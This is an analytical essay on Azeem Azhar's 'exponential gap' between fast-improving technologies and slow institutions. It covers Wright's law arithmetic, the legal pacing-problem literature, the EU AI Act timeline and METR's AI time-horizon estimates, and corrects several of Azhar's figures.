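# Azeem Azhar's "exponential gap" between technology and institutions

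## Azhar's argument: fast technologies, slow institutions

Azeem Azhar, a British entrepreneur and writer, uses the term "exponential gap" for the growing distance between what a few fast-improving technologies make possible and what laws, firms and customs can handle. He set out the idea in a 2021 book, published as *Exponential* in the UK and *The Exponential Age* in the US and Canada. He argues that computing, artificial intelligence and a few other technologies improve by a roughly steady percentage every year, so their gains compound, while the institutions around them change in small steps. Azhar attributes much of the present friction over technology to that mismatch, including disputes over monopoly, gig work and online privacy.

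Azhar wrote about technology for The Guardian and business for The Economist, and later founded a company that analysed social media. In 2015 he started Exponential View, a newsletter that has since become a small research and media company. By November 2026 it had about ten staff in London and nearly 170,000 subscribers, according to Azhar and Swedback's *Model Behavior* (2026), an interview on Substack. Reviewers mostly liked his book, *Exponential*. Time praised its "clear conceptual framework" but wanted more on biology. Brian Clegg, writing on a popular-science blog, thought the ideas important, the central observation not very original and the prose dull. Clegg has a point about originality, since sociologists and lawyers had been describing for decades how institutions lag behind technology. Azhar adds an account of why the technologies compound, and much of it can be checked with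 simple arithmetic.

### Which technologies count

Azhar defines an exponential technology as one that improves by at least 10 per cent a year, at roughly constant cost, for decades. The 10 per cent minimum excludes slow exponential growth, such as that of a savings account earning 1 per cent a year. At 10 per cent a year, a technology becomes twice as good in a little over seven years and about seventeen times as good in thirty.

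His candidates must also be general-purpose technologies, which people can use across most of the economy and reorganise work and life around, as they did with electricity and the car. He finds four families: computing and AI, energy, biology, and manufacturing. In *Exponential Gap*, a talk to software executives, Azhar says computing per dollar grows by about 44 or 45 per cent a year. This is his version of Moore's law, the chip industry's long-running pattern of doubling the density of its circuits every couple of years. The energy family covers solar panels, wind turbines and batteries. Lithium-ion battery packs cost about $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and were approaching $100 when he spoke, a fall of about 20 per cent a year. In biology he cites the price of sequencing a human genome, which fell from some $400 million to just under $1,000 by 2018, and the cost of reprogramming cells,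 which was halving every year. In manufacturing he points to 3D printing, which improves by 29 per cent a year on his figures.

These families do not meet the definition equally well. Computing has decades of improvement behind it, but the figure for cell reprogramming covered five or six years. Azhar also conceded in the same talk that the price of sequencing had stopped falling, which he attributed to the state of competition in that market. In an interview about the book for McKinsey's *Author Talks*, he called manufacturing the "most nascent" of the four. For biology and 3D printing, then, the claim is partly a forecast that recent trends will last.

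### Why the gains compound

Azhar names three drivers: learning, standardisation and networks. Learning matters most. In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright noticed that aircraft became cheaper to build as engineers built more of them. Azhar gives the saving as roughly 15 per cent of the unit cost each time the total number ever built doubled. The regularity now goes by the name of Wright's law, and its usual form is

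C(x) = C1·x^(-b)

Here x is cumulative output (every unit made so far), C1 is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(-b). The saving per doubling is therefore 1 − 2^(-b), which *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017), a paper on investing in such technologies, defines as the learning rate. A learning rate of 20 per cent corresponds to a b of about 0.32. If the first unit costs $100, the 5,000th then costs about $6.45 and the 15,000th about $4.53. (Azhar, describing a chart in his talk, rounded these down rather generously to about $5 and $3.)

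Azhar prefers Wright's law, which holds that people improve a product by making it, to Moore's law, which ties progress to the calendar. In Tech Brew's *Tech is improving at an exponential rate*, an interview from the time of the book, he recalled wondering as a young man what would happen if everyone in the chip industry went on strike for two years. Chips obviously would not get faster.

But this means that time does not appear in the formula at all. To get from Wright's law to an exponential fall in cost over the years, one has to add an assumption about output. Suppose cumulative output grows by a constant fraction g each year, so that after t years it has reached x0·(1+g)^t. Put that into the formula and the cost becomes

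C(t) = C(0)·(1+g)^(-b·t)

which falls by the same percentage every year. With a learning rate of 20 per cent and cumulative output growing at 40 per cent a year, the yearly multiplier is 1.4^(-0.32), or about 0.90. Cost falls by about 10 per cent a year, which is just Azhar's threshold. With the 15 per cent learning rate he quotes for aircraft, cumulative output would have to grow by about 57 per cent a year for the same result.

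If the factory makes the same number of units every year, cumulative output doubles by year two, again by year four and again by year eight, but it has doubled only five times by year 32. Unit cost is then a third of what it was in the first year and is falling by 1 per cent a year. The engineers still learn at the same rate per doubling, but the technology is no longer exponential because people aren't buying more of it each year.

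So the argument depends on demand that keeps growing, and Azhar describes a loop that could sustain it. As a product gets cheaper, people find uses for it that made no sense at the old price, manufacturers expand to meet the new demand, and in expanding they learn to make it even more cheaply. His family owned one camera when he was seven, and 42 years later his household had 55, counting those in its phones and cars. Governments can also start the loop. He credits German subsidies for solar panels with creating the demand that allowed manufacturers, particularly in China, to drive down their costs.

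Falling prices alone will often not keep the loop growing exponentially. Suppose a 1 per cent price cut raises yearly sales by e per cent. Cumulative output x then grows according to dx/dt = k·x^(b·e), where k is a constant. Growth is exponential only if b·e equals 1, and faster still if b·e is above 1. At a learning rate of 20 per cent, sales would have to rise by about 3.1 per cent for every 1 per cent off the price, which is a very strong response. If buyers respond more weakly, growth and the yearly percentage fall in cost both slow unless something else keeps widening the market.

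Azhar's other two drivers apply when firms agree on standard parts and interfaces. One component can then serve many products, its makers reach more buyers, and what they learn in one market carries over to others. His favourite example is the satellite. Ten years before his talk, engineers mostly built satellites to order, and each weighed around three tonnes. They then increasingly adopted the CubeSat, a small-satellite format with set dimensions and some electrical standards. A typical CubeSat weighs a few kilograms and can use parts from consumer electronics. The number in orbit rose steeply from about 2012.

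By networks he means trade, finance and information. Global supply chains enlarge the market, venture capital funds a technology's early, unprofitable stage, and the internet shortens the time from a research result to a working product. The RSA encryption method dates from the mid-1970s and took some thirty years to become common on personal computers. He contrasts this with a story from a Cambridge lecture, transcribed in the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Azeem Azhar* (2022). An Irish schoolgirl who had never programmed built a system that screened cervical smears more accurately than a typical consultant, using techniques that researchers had written up only three years earlier. He acknowledged that this was at laboratory scale and not in a hospital. The story is good evidence of how fast methods spread, but it gives little indication of how fast clinics change.

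Azhar told Tech Brew that Wright's law, which links falling costs to learning through production, is a better predictor than Moore's law, which links them to the passage of time. The evidence for this is weaker than he suggests. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that cumulative production has tended to follow a fairly smooth exponential trend, and when it does, the two laws yield similar forecasts. A two-year strike would make their forecasts differ, but industries seldom stop work for that long, so the data rarely include such a case. Azhar's causal story is plausible, and the strike example is a good argument for it, but a long record of falling prices does not prove it.

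### Misjudging compound growth

Azhar's first explanation for the gap is that people are bad at estimating compound growth. Fast technology would not by itself open a gap if people saw it coming and prepared, but he thinks they mostly do not.

Azhar asks the reader to imagine sitting at the top of Wembley Stadium when it starts to rain. A drop or two falls in the first minute, and the number of drops doubles every minute. Getting out of the stadium takes 30 minutes. By minute 47 about 141 trillion drops are falling each minute, or nearly 600 million litres of water, so anyone who wants to be out by then must leave by minute 17. But at minute 17 only about half a litre a minute is falling over the entire stadium, too little for anyone to notice or to leave a match over. Even at minute 37, the flow is only a thousandth of what it will be at minute 47.

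Psychologists call the underlying error exponential growth bias. Azhar cites a study in which researchers asked Swedish adults what 100 kronor would grow to in 30 years at 7 per cent interest. The correct answer is 761 kronor, but the median answer was 410, and more than 60 per cent of respondents guessed too low. Without compounding, the total would be 310 kronor, so the typical respondent allowed for some compounding, but far too little.

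Azhar makes a similar arithmetic error in the other direction. He writes that halving the cost of computation every couple of years makes it 100 times cheaper in a decade. Five halvings make it only 32 times cheaper, and a hundredfold fall requires a halving every 18 months. Elsewhere in the book he says Moore's law produces a 32,000-fold improvement over thirty years, which is correct for a doubling every two years. At a hundredfold per decade, the improvement would be a millionfold. The error doesn't affect his argument, but it shows how much a small change in doubling time matters.

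Experts do badly as well. In the early 1980s the consultancy McKinsey told the telephone company AT&T to expect about 900,000 American mobile subscribers by 2000, and more than 100 million Americans had a mobile phone by then. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that publishes a yearly energy outlook, projected in 2009 that the figure for solar power in 2015 would be five gigawatts. The figure for 2009 itself was already eight. The agency raised its projection for 2015 again and again, reaching 24 gigawatts in 2012 and 35 in 2014, and the outcome was 56. (Azhar presents these numbers as the world's solar capacity. They are the right size for the capacity that people installed in a single year; the world's total had passed 200 gigawatts by 2015.)

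The solar forecasts are striking because they missed in the same direction year after year, even though the forecasters could see their previous misses. They are a different kind of evidence from the savings question, because energy modellers use computers to calculate compound growth, so poor mental arithmetic cannot fully explain the errors. A model that assumed governments were about to withdraw their subsidies would produce errors in the same direction. Azhar adds a second bias, anchoring, which is the habit of adjusting too little from the first number available. This seems closer to what happened.

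Azhar also grants that enthusiasts overestimate technological progress. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that by 2019 a $1,000 computer would roughly match the computing ability of a human brain, and Azhar calls this optimistic. His account of the gap requires the people who run institutions to underestimate progress more often than not. His examples suggest that they do, but he chose them himself, so they may not be representative.

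### Institutions that hold still

Azhar uses "institution" broadly to mean any lasting arrangement that helps people relate to one another. Examples include companies, states, the rule of law, intellectual property law, and the unwritten rule about whether a teenager may use a phone at dinner. Such arrangements are useful largely because they are stable. In his talk to the software executives, he pointed out that the Latin root of the word has to do with standing in place, and that something that changed every day would be a craze, not an institution. That stability also makes institutions slow to adapt, which is his second cause of the gap.

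Kodak is his main example. In 1975 Steve Sasson, an engineer at the company, built a toaster-sized device that recorded pictures electronically. At the time, Kodak sold 90 per cent of the photographic film in the United States and 85 per cent of the cameras. Sasson extrapolated from Moore's law and correctly predicted that digital cameras would begin to compete with film in 15 to 20 years. His managers, few of whom expected to be at the firm by then, were not very excited. Kodak later made digital cameras, and in 2001, nine years before Instagram, it bought a photo-sharing website called Ofoto, but its executives used the site to sell prints. The company filed for bankruptcy in 2012.

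The Kodak case is useful because it separates poor forecasting from institutional inertia. Someone at Kodak had correctly projected the exponential trend two decades in advance. Better forecasting would not have saved the firm, because the obstacles were its profitable film business and a settled idea of what the company was for.

Azhar allows an exception for wars and other catastrophes, which can make institutions change very fast. His example is the International Monetary Fund, which he says was created less than a year after delegates proposed it at the Bretton Woods conference of July 1944. This is also slightly off, since the Fund's founding articles took effect in December 1945, some seventeen months after the conference, though that is still quick for such a body. Azhar takes little comfort from the exception, because it took a world war to produce that speed.

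### Harms, and who gains

The harms Azhar describes arise where people still apply old rules to new kinds of business. Competition authorities, for example, learned to identify monopolies by looking for firms that raise prices or stifle innovation. Many digital firms give their main product away, so an authority that tests for high prices may find nothing wrong. Yet these firms grow through network effects, where each new user makes the service more valuable to the others, and such markets tend to end up with one dominant firm. Azhar remarks that he can name four successful car brands but not four successful American search engines.

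Gig work raises a similar difficulty. Labour law inherited two categories from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, employee and independent business. Someone who bids for short jobs through an app fits neither, so their rights are unclear. Companies also now buy and sell details of people's lives that once had no commercial interest, a trade that existing privacy safeguards were not designed for.

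Azhar's historical parallel is industrial Britain, where the economy grew for about fifty years while workers' wages stood still. The average working week lengthened from 41.5 hours in the 1760s to 53.6 in 1830, and was close to 57 by the 1870s. Industry eventually made nearly everyone richer, but several generations of labourers died before that happened. Azhar sees this as an earlier gap between technical and political change, and expects the present one to open over years rather than decades.

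The parallel supports Azhar's main point but complicates another. He says the British state was so slow to regulate factories because its rulers were an aristocratic and agrarian elite with little interest in working conditions. That explanation depends on who held power, and it would apply even if the steam engine had improved at half the speed.

He would probably not object, because his own argument ends with power. "The fundamental issue about the exponential gap is actually about power," Azhar told the software executives. People who understand the technologies early become rich, which he does not think is necessarily a problem, but they can also set terms for everyone else. Developers write the rules of an online space in code, and its users have no vote. He told the same audience that the average software developer at Uber earned about $150,000 a year and the average driver about $30,000.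 He also said that over forty years about 10 per cent of national income in the richer Western countries had shifted from workers to companies, and he blamed about two thirds of the shift on advanced technologies and the processes around them. That trend is hard to reconcile with his dates, since he told McKinsey's interviewer both that the change of pace became perceptible only in the middle of the 2010s and that labour's share had been falling for nearly fifty years.

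Azhar does not think any of this is inevitable. He rejects technological determinism, the belief that technology develops along its own path and society can only follow. He also rejects the claim that technology is neutral and only its users are to blame. *Reclaiming the technology juggernaut* (2021), a sympathetic review from Drone Wars, connects that claim with the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Peter Diamandis. In a passage that Flint singles out in *A tech evangelist with soul*, Azhar writes that technologies are "artefacts built by people", and he argues that these people put their own preferences into the design.

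Azhar is much closer to the determinists on speed. In a summary of *The Exponential Age*, he writes that slowing technical development "seems to be impossible", because the pace results from countless engineers and firms learning from experience and responding to markets. The book describes the whole era as nearly inevitable. He thinks people can choose the direction of technology, however, and this view shapes the remedies he proposes. His usual diagram, with one line rising steeply and another almost flat, cannot show direction, as he admitted to his audience in Cambridge.

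## The pacing problem in law and AI governance

Versions of Azhar's argument go back about a century. Sociologists first applied it to culture as a whole. Lawyers later narrowed it to legislatures, regulators and courts and called it the pacing problem, the name most people in AI governance know it by. These earlier writers differ from Azhar on what falls behind and why, and in places they explain better than he does why institutions adapt slowly.

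### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

The American sociologist William Ogburn introduced the term "cultural lag" in 1922. He separated material culture, such as tools and machines, from non-material culture, such as laws, customs and beliefs. The two depend on each other, and when one changes faster, Ogburn called the result "maladjustment". The reference article *Cultural Lag* gives the car as his best-known example. Cars could go much faster than earlier traffic before anyone had adapted the roads to them.

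Ogburn also tried to explain the delay. Machines injured American workers for decades before the states passed laws to compensate them, although the idea was already available, since Germany had a compensation scheme by 1884. Ogburn pointed out that most state legislatures met only every two years, and that representatives of the whole public had to pass a law that would benefit only one class of people. Many reforms also cost richer people money.

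Ogburn acknowledged that cultural lag is hard to demonstrate. It requires showing that an institution suited its conditions at one date and no longer suited them at another, and any arrangement starts to look late once somebody thinks of a better one. Critics attacked the concept as subjective. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of the idea's history, attributes its long popularity to letting social scientists take sides while appearing impartial. Azhar's exponential gap has the same difficulty, since someone has to judge what institutions ought to be able to handle.

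David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a different problem in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do know, "control has become costly and slow". Because this dilemma is about knowledge, it could arise even when a technology develops slowly and legislators act quickly. Speed makes it worse when people come to depend on a technology faster than researchers can learn what it does. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that writers constantly cite the dilemma but neglect Collingridge's answers. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open and to prefer the ones in which they could correct mistakes.

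Larry Downes, an American business writer, came closest to Azhar's wording. In *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), twelve years before Azhar, he contrasted technology, which changes exponentially, with social, economic and legal systems, which change incrementally. He had already compared intellectual property law with Moore's law in a magazine column, *IP Law Versus Moore's Law* (2007). A jury had just ordered Microsoft to pay Alcatel-Lucent $1.5 billion in a patent dispute over MP3 compression, and Viacom had sued YouTube for $1 billion over clips that users had posted. Downes expected such disputes to get worse before they got better.

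The term "pacing problem" spread in large part through an Arizona State University project and the book it produced, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). Gary Marchant, a law professor, says one of the problem's two causes is that legislators write laws as if circumstances won't change. In 1990 the US Congress tied a graduated series of clean-air requirements to the ozone limit then in force, although the same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed the limit in 1997, the requirements no longer made sense, and extensive litigation followed.

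The other cause Marchant gives is that legal institutions are getting slower. Legislatures deadlock, and American agencies must produce more and more analysis before they can issue a rule, a trend lawyers call ossification. Court cases take years, and the judges who heard Microsoft's antitrust appeal said that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

This claim is stronger than Azhar's argument requires, since he needs to show only that institutions are slow. Marchant concedes that scholars dispute how far ossification has gone and what causes it. His evidence on technology is also mixed. He reports that the cost of DNA sequencing had fallen 100,000-fold in a decade, but also that worldwide patent applications grew by 4.7 per cent a year, less than half of Azhar's threshold for an exponential technology.

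### What goes wrong in the law

The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, is wary of the popular picture of a race between law and technology, because it assumes that the progress of both can be measured. Azhar's diagram has this problem, since it is hard to think of a unit for its vertical axis that would suit both computer chips and contract law. Bennett Moses instead asks what legal problems a new technology causes, and she finds four kinds. Many inventions, such as the electric can opener, cause none. In an earlier article, *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, she wrote that killing is murder whatever device the killer uses.

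New conduct sometimes needs its own law, as railways and in vitro fertilisation (IVF) did. Biological weapons are a clear case for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, reports that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. Criminal law already covers anyone who uses a biological weapon, but it does not specify what developers should test for before releasing a model, and most of the industry's precautions were voluntary.

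Uncertainty arises when lawyers cannot tell how an existing rule applies. Before IVF, the woman who gave birth to a child was also its genetic mother. IVF made it possible for these to be two different women, so a rule that gave custody to "the mother" became ambiguous. For AI, much of the uncertainty is about liability. If an AI agent causes a loss, responsibility might lie with the company that trained the model, the firm that built a product on it, the business that deployed it or the user. Bengio and colleagues add that harm can be hard to trace to any particular design choice.

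A rule can also cover too much or too little. Bennett Moses imagines a ban on vehicles in a park, meant to keep out noise and pollution. The ban would exclude a silent "bubble car" that bounced harmlessly off people, but might admit a noisy "hover car" that flew above the grass. Laws on sexual images have both problems when applied to AI. Many laws against sharing someone's intimate pictures were written for real photographs and did not cover generated ones. Laws against making images of child sexual abuse can stop safety researchers from checking whether a model will produce them.

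A rule becomes obsolete when its premise is no longer true. In American federal courts, a witness who knows a person's voice can authenticate a recording of it. That made sense when voices were hard to fake. Voice cloning is now cheap, so recognizing a voice is much weaker evidence that a recording is real.

Better drafting can prevent only some of these problems. A legislator can reduce ordinary vagueness, for example by stating whether a bicycle counts as a vehicle, but cannot settle in advance a question that nobody has foreseen. Bennett Moses therefore doubts that "technology-neutral" statutes will stay neutral as technology changes. She looks to courts, agencies and law reform bodies, which can adjust the rules afterwards. Azhar's exponential gap, as a single distance between two lines, doesn't show which institution has to act. That depends on the problem. A court can settle an uncertainty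 when a case comes up, while a missing law usually has to wait for a legislature.

### What Azhar adds and what he lacks

Azhar's exponential gap is broader than the pacing problem because he also counts companies and customs as institutions. It covers a company like Kodak, which the pacing problem leaves out. This breadth is new only compared with the legal literature, since Ogburn's cultural lag already covered the family, business and morals.

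Azhar's mechanism, Wright's law, is a more substantial addition. Marchant lists exponential trends without explaining them. Ogburn did explain accelerating change, and the profile *William Fielding Ogburn* summarises his view that inventions in one part of a culture set off inventions in others. Wright's law can also give a rate, which Ogburn's explanation does not, if the growth of output is known.

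Azhar's claim about power also differs from Ogburn's. Ogburn thought reform was slow partly because some powerful groups stood to lose from it. Azhar is more concerned with the period before reform, when the designers of essential technologies "get a chance to shape how we all live", as he puts it in a passage quoted on the technologist Irving Wladawsky-Berger's blog.

Azhar argues that technology advances exponentially, but he largely assumes that institutions change slowly, and he has no theory of how law changes. The stability of institutions does not explain why one legislature acts in months and another takes decades, or which disputes a judge could settle without a new statute. The legal scholars have at least partial answers to these questions.

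### Monthly gains and laws that take years

Writers on AI governance have mostly combined these older ideas. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, trace the pacing problem to several causes. Developers know more about their products than regulators do, and technology companies can pay much higher salaries than governments. Interest groups lobby to keep arrangements that suit them. Regulators also face Collingridge's dilemma because they need to anticipate a technology's effects. Most of these causes would hold regulators back even if AI improved slowly.

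Bengio and colleagues do make speed the issue. They write that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. They report that in early 2026 AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Agents have gone well beyond that since. A threefold rise in a year means a doubling time of seven to eight months, so legislators who spent three years on a law would see between four and five doublings.

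The report also describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose useless or harmful rules, while those that wait for good evidence may leave people exposed. This is close to the Collingridge dilemma, but at least 700 million people already use the leading AI systems every week. Faster legislation alone would not solve the problem, because governments would also need to learn about the harms faster.

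Bengio and colleagues give the compute threshold as an example of a rule that is becoming less effective. Some governments decide which models need extra precautions by how much computation developers used to train them. The EU's threshold is 10^25 arithmetic operations. Training compute is a rough guide to a model's abilities, and developers can calculate it before release. But developers now get large improvements by letting a model use more computation when it answers, so that it works through intermediate steps first. A training threshold doesn't count that computation, so a model below it may be as capable as one above it.

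In Bennett Moses's terms, the rule covers too little, and over time it will probably cover too much as well. If computing per dollar grows by 45 per cent a year, as Azhar says, the cost of reaching any fixed threshold halves in less than two years, and ordinary models will eventually cross it.

Reuel and Undheim (2024) warned in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* that better algorithms might deliver the same abilities with less training. They also criticised the EU for writing its threshold into law with no provision for revising it. That criticism was wrong, because Article 51 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend the threshold as technology develops, without a new act of parliament. The law is less static than the one in Marchant's ozone example, though the Commission still has to use the power in time.

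### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the standard case of the pacing problem because the technology changed while legislators were still writing the law. The European Commission proposed the Act 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Reuel and Undheim cover its early history, and Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, gives the later dates as amended by the EU in 2026.

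| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2024 | The European Parliament approves the Act, now with rules for general-purpose models |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | The rules for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act begins to apply generally |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements begin for high-risk uses such as hiring (originally August 2026) |
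| 2 August 2028 | Requirements begin for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers (originally August 2027) |

The original draft of the EU AI Act sorted AI systems into tiers by how risky their uses were. A program that ranked job applicants would face heavy duties, and a spam filter almost none. A general-purpose model has no single use, so it did not fit any tier, and the negotiators had to add separate rules for it. Reuel and Undheim point out that they could do this only because negotiations were still open. If such models had taken off after the Act became law, it might have been largely ineffective against them.

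The EU's slowness in regulating AI helped, partly by luck, which complicates the usual lesson that law should move faster. If the EU had finished legislating in early 2022, its law would have had no rules for the kind of AI that mattered most a year later.

The postponements are harder to defend in that way. The Commission proposed them in November 2025, largely because the technical standards for companies were not ready, and many European firms had asked for more time. The delay came more from slow institutions than from fast-moving AI. As of December 2026, more than five and a half years after the Commission proposed the Act, it applies in general, but its main requirements for high-risk systems do not.

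### Three lags in embodied AI

Liu writes about embodied AI, meaning AI in machines that sense and act in the physical world, such as warehouse robots and humanoids. Liu divides the delay in governing it into three parts. Observational lag is the time until officials can reliably see where firms are using the machines and what the machines change. Institutional lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response. Distributive lag is the time from a measurable effect on wages, hours or regional employment until help reaches the people affected.

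The observational part matters, for example, when robots take over carrying goods around a warehouse while the workers go on picking, packing and handling exceptions. Nobody has lost a job, so the unemployment figures stay the same, even though the pace and content of the work have changed. A government that could pass laws overnight would still respond late, because its statistics would give it no reason to act.

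Liu also sets a strict test for when a lag ends. A response counts only if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal review, activates a funded programme or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. Under this definition, gaps can be measured in months and compared across industries or countries, which partly answers Ogburn's worry about measurement and Bennett Moses's objection to the race metaphor. Liu would also record the share of deployments that are reported, because a government can respond quickly to the few it knows about.

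However, Liu has not yet measured any of the three lags and acknowledges that data on robots running general AI models are still limited. Most of these robots are in research, pilots or early commercial use, and the costs of installation, safety certification and maintenance may slow their spread. Existing figures mostly describe conventional industrial robots. Factories worldwide had 177 of these for every 10,000 employees in 2024.

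## Is the gap real? Four objections and the evidence

Liu measures three lags in months, but Azhar's diagram has no unit on its vertical axis. This is a bigger problem than Bennett Moses's complaint about the race metaphor suggests. Depending on what the axis measures, a steady institution may not fall behind an exponential technology at all.

### Counting rules and counting years

Suppose a technology's capability doubles every d years, and each doubling creates one new problem that needs one new rule. After t years the number of rules needed is

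N(t) = t/d

which is a straight line. A legislature that passes r suitable rules a year can keep up for ever, provided r is at least 1/d. If the technology doubles every two years, that means one rule every two years. If it doubles every seven months, it means about 1.7 rules a year, which most parliaments could manage.

Now suppose that the need for rules grows in proportion to capability itself. Then

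N(t) = N(0)·2^(t/d)

and no fixed number of rules a year will be enough for long. Azhar's diagram makes sense only if something like this is true, and he doesn't argue for it.

Real institutions probably face a mixture. Lawmaking looks closer to the first case, because rules govern kinds of conduct, and a chip that runs twice as fast mostly lets people do more of what they already do. Casework looks closer to the second. If ten times as many employers use software to screen job applicants, a regulator can expect roughly ten times as many complaints, even if hiring law needs no change. A country could therefore have adequate AI laws and far too few people to enforce them.

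A better defence of Azhar works even if the need for rules grows linearly. Suppose a rule takes L years to go from first draft to taking effect, and the technology's capability doubles every d years. When the rule takes effect, the technology is 2^(L/d) times as capable as the one its drafters studied. With a three-year delay and a two-year doubling time, it is 2.8 times as capable, and a carefully drafted rule might still work. With the same delay and a seven-month doubling time, it is about 35 times as capable.

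A constant delay is therefore enough to cause trouble, but it doesn't make the gap widen proportionally, because the multiple stays the same as long as L and d do. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, the two lines would run parallel. The gap widens proportionally only if institutions get slower, as Marchant believes American ones have, or if the doubling time gets shorter.

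For AI, the doubling time does seem to have shortened, at least on the best-known measure. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task it has a 50 per cent chance of completing, measured by the time a human expert needs. In January METR (2026) put the doubling time of this horizon at 196.5 days since the record began in 2019, and at 130.8 days since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives the latest figure, 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

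| Doubling time | Growth during a three-year delay |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.8-fold |
| 7 months | 35-fold |
| 196.5 days (METR, whole record) | 48-fold |
| 130.8 days (METR, since 2023) | about 330-fold |
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | about 1,000-fold |

A model that can handle tasks a thousand times longer is not a thousand times as useful or as dangerous, so the bottom rows are less alarming than they look. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks also come from just three fields: software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear success criteria, and a program can score them. The human times come from skilled contractors who were new to the task, and someone who already knew the project would probably be faster. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with time horizons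 of very different lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

The tests are also running out of hard tasks. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the task suite it used in mid-2026, and it had timed human attempts at only 5 of the suite's 31 long tasks. When it corrected a modelling mistake, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 per cent. In a March note, METR (2026) warned that modelling choices matter more as models near the top of the scale.

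For the delay formula, however, the doubling time matters, not the horizon itself. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, and testing that would require data METR has not released.

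Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a more serious criticism. He compares time-horizon estimates on METR's scale with data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. Naam extrapolated these estimates from the models' scores on another index, so they are not METR's own measurements. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If he is right, the doubling time for ordinary research work is much longer than 3.6 months and the multiples in the table are too high.

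They may still be about right for some of governments' biggest worries. Hacking resembles METR's tasks more than office work does, because it is software work and an attack usually either succeeds or fails. Lawmakers may therefore face something like the bottom rows of the table when they regulate AI in cyberattacks, but they have more time to regulate AI in accounting.

### Most technologies are slower than chips

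Azhar can also look selective because he built his argument on a few very fast technologies, and most technologies improve much more slowly than computer chips. The best evidence for this is *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020), which sorted about five million US patents from 1976 to 2015 into 1,757 fields.

For most of these fields nobody has measured performance over decades, so Singh and colleagues estimated the rate of improvement from patent citations. A patent is central if many chains of citation between earlier and later inventions run through it. Among 30 technologies with good performance records, those whose patents were more central had improved faster. Singh and colleagues fitted an equation to those 30 and applied it to the rest.

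The average field improves by about 19 per cent a year. Nearly 83 per cent of fields improve by less than 25 per cent a year, and more than 60 per cent by less than 12.5. Candles, for example, improve by 2.8 per cent. Only 201 of the 1,757 fields improve faster than integrated circuits, which the paper puts at 36.5 per cent, and most of the very fast ones involve software. The version published in 2021 has slightly different figures. MIT News reported them as a range from 2 to 216 per cent a year, with chips at 42.

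These numbers weaken Azhar's case less than they seem to. Singh and colleagues model every field as exponential, so they disagree with him only about rates, and his threshold is just 10 per cent. They don't report how many fields fall below that threshold. The curve they fitted to their results implies about 41 per cent, but it underestimates the share below 12.5 per cent, so the true figure could be nearer half.

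If around half of all technologies pass, the threshold has the opposite problem and lets in too many. On these estimates, internal combustion engines improve by 14 per cent a year and electrical connectors by 17, yet nobody thinks connectors are changing too fast for governments to handle. Azhar's definition therefore depends much more on his second condition, that a technology must be usable across most of the economy, than the word "exponential" suggests.

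The estimates for Azhar's own technology families are mixed. Semiconductors improve by 42.6 per cent a year, close to his figure for computing. Batteries and fuel cells improve by 13.3 per cent, compared with the 20 per cent yearly fall in battery prices that he reported. The field that covers making, detecting and copying biological molecules improves by only 5.6 per cent, which would fail his test. That last estimate is hard to reconcile with the enormous fall in the price of sequencing a genome, and it may reflect the limits of judging a technology by its citations more than the pace of progress in biology.

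Prices since 2021 are mixed as well. In BloombergNEF's yearly survey, the average lithium-ion battery pack cost $132 per kilowatt-hour in 2021, $151 in 2022 and $108 in 2025. From 2021 to 2025 the price fell about 5 per cent a year, or roughly 9 per cent after inflation, which is just short of Azhar's threshold. The price of genome sequencing, which had stalled, started to fall again. In 2022 a new company, Ultima Genomics, promised a genome for $100, and the market leader, Illumina, announced machines that it said would bring the price down to $200. This fits Azhar's view that the stall came from weak competition.

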